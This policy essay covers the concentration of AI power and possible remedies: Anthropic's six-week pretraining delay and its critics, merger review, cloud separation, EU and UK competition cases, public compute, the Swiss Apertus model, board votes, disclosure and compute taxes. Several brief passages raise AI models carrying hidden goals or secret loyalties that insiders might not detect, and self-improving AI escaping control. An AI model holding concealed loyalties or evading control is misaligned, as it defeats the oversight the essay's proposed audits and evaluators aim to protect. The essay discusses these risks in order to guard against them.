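Recent evidence from Britain supports part of this worry. On 24 November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly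 all of those it had seen.

This is good evidence that open models help attackers, but weaker evidence for banning them, because some attackers would switch to resold access and a ban in one country would not remove existing copies. Better security would help against attackers using either open models or resold access, although many small organisations don't have it.

Biological weapons could justify a stricter rule because a new vaccine takes months to reach people, while a company can install a software fix in a day. A model that enabled many users to cause an epidemic would be dangerous even if almost all of them meant no harm. So a sensible rule would depend on what each model can do. Delay also has some value, because a government that holds back a model can release it later but can't undo a release.

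Open models lag the best closed ones by several months, which gives defenders time to look for weaknesses with better models than most attackers have. But the owners of the closed models decide which defenders can use them.

Outside researchers can search an open-weight model for hidden goals or loyalties, but a developer could release a clean model and keep a disloyal one for its own use.

Open releases also help followers catch up, and in the race model a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. If a release cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.2, with enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. But it would also make the leader less able to dictate terms to everyone else.

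### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic tested whether a leading company will slow down alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

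Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive calls the broader strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and believes careful companies can build it safely.

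The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the six-week pretraining delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic can keep developing methods with its existing models during the delay.

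The waiting periods have more effect in these forecasts, because they would apply to every new model.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

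Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for the arrival of superintelligence, which the shorter wait delays by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this is not independent confirmation. All these figures depend on guesses about how quickly AI will speed up research.

Days of delay are also an incomplete measure of the pause, because the benefit could last for years if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal. Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic is giving up by pausing. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and was using its machines for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

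Some critics consider the steps far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If six more generations of Claude would lead to the critical level of ability, as he supposes, waits of 14 days each would add at most 84 days. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than America's lead over China, and recommends pausing AI research at once while negotiating with China.

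The Center for AI Safety had made a broader charge on 18 November, twelve days before Amodei announced the delay. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which it organised, says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape control, "yet races to build it first". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The signatories include Nate Soares, who thinks such AI would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, known for wanting AI to advance faster. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

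Anthropic both warns and races, and Amodei acknowledges the tension, saying that being ahead accelerates the whole field. He and the critics disagree about whether Anthropic's example does more good than its speed does harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that leading makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the benefit doesn't justify the harm, especially as Amodei admits that a company can also set an example from second place.

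The six-week delay is still evidence that a leading company may slow down alone. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay equals half of it. But the race model suggests that a company can wait only about as long as its lead lasts, and Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Longer delays would need rules that also bind other developers.

### Rules for few or many

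Outside evaluators could address both concerns, however many developers there are. Amodei proposes giving them access similar to an employee's, as some banks do with their supervisors, so that they can examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, but a law would make them harder to dismiss.

It would also help if companies published rules for using their own models, including who may use an unreleased model, for what purposes, and who reviews the records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies also disclose how they divide their compute between customers, safety work and research into new capabilities, and that an independent auditor check the figures. These disclosures could show whether a pause was real. In the race model, however, knowing more about rivals'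 abilities makes the race more dangerous. Auditors could reduce this problem by publishing a company's safety practices and total compute use while keeping its technical results confidential.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block a company from releasing a dangerous model, or even from using it internally, and Lifland agrees. This power could stop a reckless owner, but it would also give officials a new way to punish a company they disliked, as the Department of War tried to do to Anthropic with the supply-chain label. Amodei therefore asks for a well-defined administrative process, which would help most if courts could review its decisions quickly.

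Tighter security can create a similar tradeoff inside a company. When fewer employees can reach a model's weights or see records of its training, the model is harder to steal, but fewer people might notice and report a secret loyalty in the model. Giving outside evaluators access to those records would restore some of that protection, though it would also give spies a few more people to target.

Larsen and Dean also propose a cap on the share of compute that a company may spend on research into new capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. A percentage cap would leave the largest companies ahead, since 15 percent of the compute OpenAI used in December 2025 is about 260,000 H100-equivalents, more than many competitors have in total. The same absolute limit for every company would equalise power more, but it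 would also help followers catch up and leave the leader less time to be careful.

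## Remedies and what each would change

The cap that Larsen and Dean propose would limit what a company may do with its chips but leave it owning them. Other remedies would change who owns the infrastructure, who may use it, who controls the companies, or who receives the income. Each can achieve its aim without changing the others. For example, a tax can take billions of dollars from a company while its founder keeps control of the board, and a new voting rule can remove a founder without giving universities any chips.

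### Mergers and the deals that avoid review

Merger control lets authorities block acquisitions, so it could stop the hyperscalers from buying CoreWeave or each other. It can't undo their past growth, because they got most of their chips by ordering them from Nvidia or designing their own.

Buyers can also avoid review. In 2026, American companies must report acquisitions above roughly $134 million, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. But the law firm Mintz (2026) explains that this duty applies only to purchases of "assets or stock". A large company can instead hire a start-up's core team and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology, which leaves behind what Torys (2026) describes as "effectively a shell company".

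In 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and 70 employees of the start-up Inflection AI, and paid $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum. Nvidia reached a similar deal with Groq, a competing chip designer, and reportedly took on about 80 percent of its engineers. A case would be hard to win because the legal test is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. In February, a group of senators asked the authorities to review such deals as they would any merger, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).

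Closing this gap would change less than the senators might hope. If Nvidia had 70 percent of the chip-design market and Groq had 0.5 percent, an outright purchase would have raised the HHI by 2 × 70 × 0.5, or 70 points. The authorities presume harm only at 100 points, so they would have had to persuade a judge that Groq might have grown into a serious competitor. Stricter review could also discourage new companies, since many founders and investors hope to sell to a large company.

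The authorities also have less information. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes a much lighter filing burden for merging companies. It also reports that Gail Slater, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, announced in February that she was leaving after less than a year. Colorado and Washington now require their own filings for some deals.

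### Separating clouds from models

A stronger remedy would bar any company from both running a cloud service and training models that compete with its customers' models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would each have to separate the two businesses. The separated cloud companies would have no models of their own to favour when chips were scarce.

Separation would also make chip ownership less concentrated. Google's cloud business uses about half of the company's AI chips, so splitting it off would replace one 25 percent share with two of 12.5 percent. The HHI for chip ownership would fall by about 312 points, to between 950 and 1,050.

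Congress imposed this kind of separation on the railroads in 1906, when it barred them from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Many railroads owned coal mines and could charge competing mines more for transport. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could still carry coal from a company whose shares it held, which let the railroads keep much of their combined mining and transport business. A similar rule for AI would therefore have to cover shareholdings as well as divisions of the same company.

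Separation could slow progress. As an independent company, Google DeepMind would lose its parent's chips and money. It would have to find investors and would become another developer that depends on someone else's machines. Alibaba, which also runs a cloud service and trains models, could keep both businesses together in China.

Limits on cross-investment would cover the ties between Anthropic and its suppliers. In its case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department asked a court in November 2024 to make Google give up its investments in AI companies. It dropped the request in March 2025, after Anthropic had argued that losing Google's money would hurt competition. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive information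 about those developers (FTC, 2025).

A narrower rule could allow the investment but ban the conditions that often come with it, such as a duty to spend the money on the investor's cloud. Developers would keep a source of funds and gain some freedom to choose their cloud provider. But cloud companies would probably invest less, which would leave Google's and Meta's own laboratories facing less competition.

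### The competition cases at the end of 2026

| Authority | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services | Designated both as gatekeepers on 8 December 2026 |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services | Accepted voluntary commitments in March, asked for more in October |
| CMA | Microsoft's business software | Final decision due by 13 February 2027 |
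| US Federal Trade Commission | Microsoft's cloud, software and AI | Demanded information from competitors early in 2026 |
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's deal with Groq | Under investigation in September 2026 |

The European decision is the furthest advanced. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper is a company that businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach their customers. The Commission opened its investigations in November 2025 and told Amazon and Microsoft in June that they appeared to qualify, according to *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026). They now have six months to make it easier for customers to move their data and change software (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*). They can be fined up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, which for Amazon would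 be about $70 billion. The Commission's first fines under the Act, in 2025, were far smaller, at €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta.

The Act is a poor fit for this market. Kirkwood notes that few of its articles were written with cloud services in mind. The Commission is still investigating whether the law suits them. It also leaves out Google's cloud, although Google owns more AI chips than Amazon or Microsoft. Google has 14 percent of the world cloud market, compared with 28 percent for Amazon and 21 percent for Microsoft.

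In 2025, an independent inquiry group at Britain's CMA found that Microsoft and Amazon took as much as 70 percent of British customers' cloud spending, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. The group wanted formal investigations that could lead to binding rules. The CMA's board decided not to prioritise them and accepted non-binding promises instead, the law firm Macfarlanes reports. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that this was "perfectly sensible and pragmatic", while an executive at Civo, a smaller cloud company, said such promises were difficult to enforce.

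Seven months later, an update described in the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) concluded that the companies could do more. This is some evidence for the critics, although promises can bring results years sooner than a contested order. The CMA has not ruled out a full investigation, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

In the United States, at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors had received demands from the FTC by mid-February (Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026)). The agency is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but over possible risks to consumers rather than competition (Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026)). Even if the authorities won everything in the table, the hyperscalers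 would still own the same chips.

### Moving between clouds

Switching rules are meant to let customers credibly threaten to leave their cloud provider. Cloud companies charge egress fees when a customer moves data to a competitor, and differences between their systems force customers to rework their software, as Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained* describes. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban switching charges.

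Data transfer fees are a minor obstacle for AI developers who want to switch cloud providers. At five cents per gigabyte, moving a million gigabytes costs $50,000. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour each costs $21.9 million, more than 400 times as much. Bigger obstacles include multi-year contracts, software written for one company's chips, and a shortage of spare capacity at other providers.

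Common technical standards would help more than free data transfers because they reduce both the cost of moving and the number of days it takes, which are both part of the formula for a supplier's leverage. In November the CMA began collecting evidence on two candidates, Kubernetes (a program that spreads work across many machines) and the systems that control who may log in. But the largest companies have the most engineers to send to standards committees, so they could steer a standard towards designs that suit them. Standards also don't help a customer move when no other cloud has spare capacity.

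### Public compute

Governments can also buy machines and lend them to researchers and small companies. For comparison, Google had the equivalent of roughly 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025.

| Programme | H100-equivalents | Budget | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | A few thousand | $2.6 billion proposed over six years | about 0.1% |
| Solstice, US Energy Department (planned) | about 230,000 | Shared with Nvidia and Oracle | about 5% |
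| JUPITER (EU and Germany) | about 24,000 | €500 million | 0.5% |
| AI gigafactories (EU, planned) | about 1.15 million | €20 billion, public and private | 23% |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | about 5,400 | £225 million | 0.1% |
| IndiaAI Mission | up to 38,000 chips, of mixed types | about $1.2 billion | under 1% |

The gigafactory figure assumes five sites, each with 100,000 chips equivalent to 2.3 H100s apiece. The comparison will be less favorable by the time the sites open. If Google's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, they would equal less than 4 percent of it at the end of 2027. The €20 billion is about what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each planned to spend, on average, every seven weeks in 2026.

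Public compute on this scale could help a lot with checking companies' claims, though it cannot compete with the hyperscalers. JUPITER could repeat GPT-4's training run in about 24 days if it ran nothing else, while the University of Texas's 600 chips would need more than two and a half years. One public machine would therefore make some otherwise impossible experiments possible, though still expensive.

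Incumbents gain from these programmes too. Nvidia supplies the chips for most of them, and in the American pilot, Nvidia and Microsoft donated part of the computing capacity and services. A researcher who depends on a donated cloud account may hesitate to criticise the donor. Governments can avoid this by owning the machines, but then officials decide which projects get time on them and can refuse research the government dislikes.

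### Apertus, a public model

Switzerland went further and used public compute to build a model. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the model, Apertus, for anyone to download in September 2025. They also published their training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data, which most companies that release weights do not publish.

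The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual estimate of the work involved is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of what GPT-4 took. The run used roughly 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $15 million at $2.50 an hour. Salaries, failed experiments and the smaller model add to that, but the total is still tiny compared with the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter.

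Apertus's base model averaged 67.5 percent on its makers' own tests of general language understanding, compared with 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, both released about a year earlier. Apertus was therefore well behind the best open-weight models at release, especially in mathematics and programming. Its strengths are openness and language coverage. About 40 percent of its training data was not in English, and it covers Swiss German and Romansh.

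Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecommunications company, offers Apertus to businesses, and a nonprofit service lets the public try it. A hospital or ministry that runs the model on its own machines can keep using it even if a foreign supplier cuts off its services. But customers who want the best model have little reason to choose Apertus, and a government would have to pay for a new version every year to keep it from falling further behind. Apertus is good evidence that a small country can afford a useful fallback, but it does little to show that public laboratories could keep pace with the frontier.

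### Votes and board seats

A one-share, one-vote rule would reduce a founder's control of a company, unlike cloud rules or public machines. It would cut Mark Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes from about 61 percent to 13.5 percent. In a milder version, a founder's extra votes would expire after a fixed time unless the other shareholders renewed them. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents American pension funds and other large shareholders, favours a limit of seven years.

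This reform moves power from founders to investors, who may be less cautious. Owners can also avoid a state's law by incorporating elsewhere. After a Delaware court cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in 2024, he moved the incorporation of both Tesla and SpaceX to Texas. A federal law or a stock exchange rule would be harder to avoid, though an exchange rule would not apply to a company that stayed private.

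Public-interest directors would represent people who own no shares. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, but the chair, whom shareholders normally choose, can break ties. An AI company with few employees could fall below such a threshold, or its employee seats could go to people who hold a lot of its stock. Governments could appoint directors instead, as the United States did with the Union Pacific railroad. From 1864 the president appointed five of its 20 directors, but they were too few to outvote the others and didn't prevent the Crédit Mobilier scandal.

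Public directors with a board majority could stop a reckless owner, but the government that appointed them would also control the company, including its models and the machines they run on. This remedy brings government and company closer together, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks a head of government allied with an AI company is the more dangerous route to lasting control. Fixed terms and appointments by several bodies, such as courts, universities and both parties in a legislature, would reduce that danger.

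### What the largest companies disclose

Disclosure is a weaker measure, but it helps outsiders see where to look. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines what large companies say about risks that the same researchers had earlier asked 272 experts to rate. It covers the world's 100 most valuable listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900, using 539 public documents. A language model sorted passages by risk, and people checked every classification.

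None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged power centralization, even though the experts had rated it among the most severe risks, and the random sample contained no acknowledgement either. Simply recognising that the risk existed or mattered would have counted, so these companies also reported no measures aimed specifically at it. Seventy-one of the 100 described some measure against AI risks. They rarely linked a measure to a particular risk, and some of the measures may help with power centralization indirectly.

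| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| Misalignment | 2% |
| Power centralization | 0% |

The group included 25 companies that provide AI infrastructure and 13 that develop general-purpose models, among them Google, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of those 13 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, and two acknowledged the risk of misalignment. Companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public. This could explain the pattern, since a company doesn't lose money by gaining power from AI.

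A company may have considered the problem internally without mentioning it in public documents. The sample also left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not listed when the researchers drew it. Their absence is a serious gap for this question because Anthropic has written publicly about the danger of a small group using AI to seize power.

Saeri and colleagues propose three tiers of reporting. Every large company would report on a few common risks, then on the risks its sector is vulnerable to, and then on the risks its role makes it responsible for. An owner of much of the world's compute might then have to explain how it limits its own power. They cite evidence that such rules can change behaviour. When Britain made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent compared with European peers. However, emissions are much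 easier to measure than power, and a company could satisfy a vague rule with general reassurances. This would be harder if the rule required specific facts, such as the largest customers' contract terms and who may use unreleased models.

### The Commission's powers over models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a systemic risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, which is less than three weeks of its spending on compute.

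Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model from a market of 450 million people. Withdrawal would hurt the company more than the fine, and the order would bind Zuckerberg or Musk as much as a chief executive whom shareholders can dismiss. But the Commission could not use these powers to make Google sell any chips. The powers also might not protect against a company that keeps its best model for internal use, because the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market.

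Companies can respond by keeping products out of Europe. Meta did so in 2024 with a model that handled images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation. Europeans would then have fewer suppliers, and competitors elsewhere could move ahead. Officials could also misuse the leverage these powers give them, although a company can challenge their decisions in the EU's courts.

### A tax on computation

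If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, a tax on computation could bring some of it back. Its revenue would be:

revenue = *r* × *N* × 8,760 × *u*

Here *r* is the tax per H100-equivalent for each hour of use, *N* is the number of H100-equivalents, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and *u* is the fraction of time the H100-equivalents are in use. If the United States taxed the five hyperscalers' 14.25 million H100-equivalents at 10 cents per hour of use, and they were in use 70 percent of the time, the tax would raise $8.7 billion a year, or about $26 per American. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, this is a 4 percent tax.

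A tax on computation cannot yet come close to replacing taxes on work. Federal taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in more than $4 trillion a year, and replacing a tenth of that would require a compute tax of more than $4.50 an hour, nearly twice the assumed rent. The tax base is growing fast, however. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year and nothing else changed, the 10-cent tax would raise about $55 billion after two years.

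A tax per chip-hour would also miss its target in some ways. It would charge a university the same rate as an advertising company. Economists have argued since a 1971 paper by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that taxing what businesses use in production usually wastes more than taxing consumption or profits. Owners could build in the Persian Gulf instead, and the country would lose both the revenue and its legal authority over the machines. A tax on sales to domestic customers would be harder to avoid. Dario Amodei suggested one of 3 percent in 2025. It would raise about $3 billion a year on the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning annually by August 2026, if it covered all their customers.

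### Public stakes and funds

A government that owns shares gains automatically when the companies do. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed that large companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their value every year, and that the fund pay all adult citizens. If the fund kept the shares, its stake after *t* years would be 1 − 0.975^*t*, or 22 percent after ten years and more than half after 28. If the shares carried votes, whoever ran the fund would eventually control every large AI company in the country. Non-voting shares would prevent this but leave today's controlling owners in charge.

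Owning part of a company also gives a government a reason to protect it from competitors and regulators. Norway's sovereign wealth fund limits this problem by investing only abroad and holding no more than 10 percent of the votes in any listed company. Countries without large AI companies could do the same and share in the profits without having any say over the companies. This approach would not work for the United States, because most of the companies are American.

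Payments from a public fund depend on political decisions. Alaska's oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Giving people their own shares would protect them from such a decision, but they could still sell too early. Russia distributed privatisation vouchers to its citizens in 1992. Many sold them cheaply, and a few businessmen accumulated large stakes in the country's industry.
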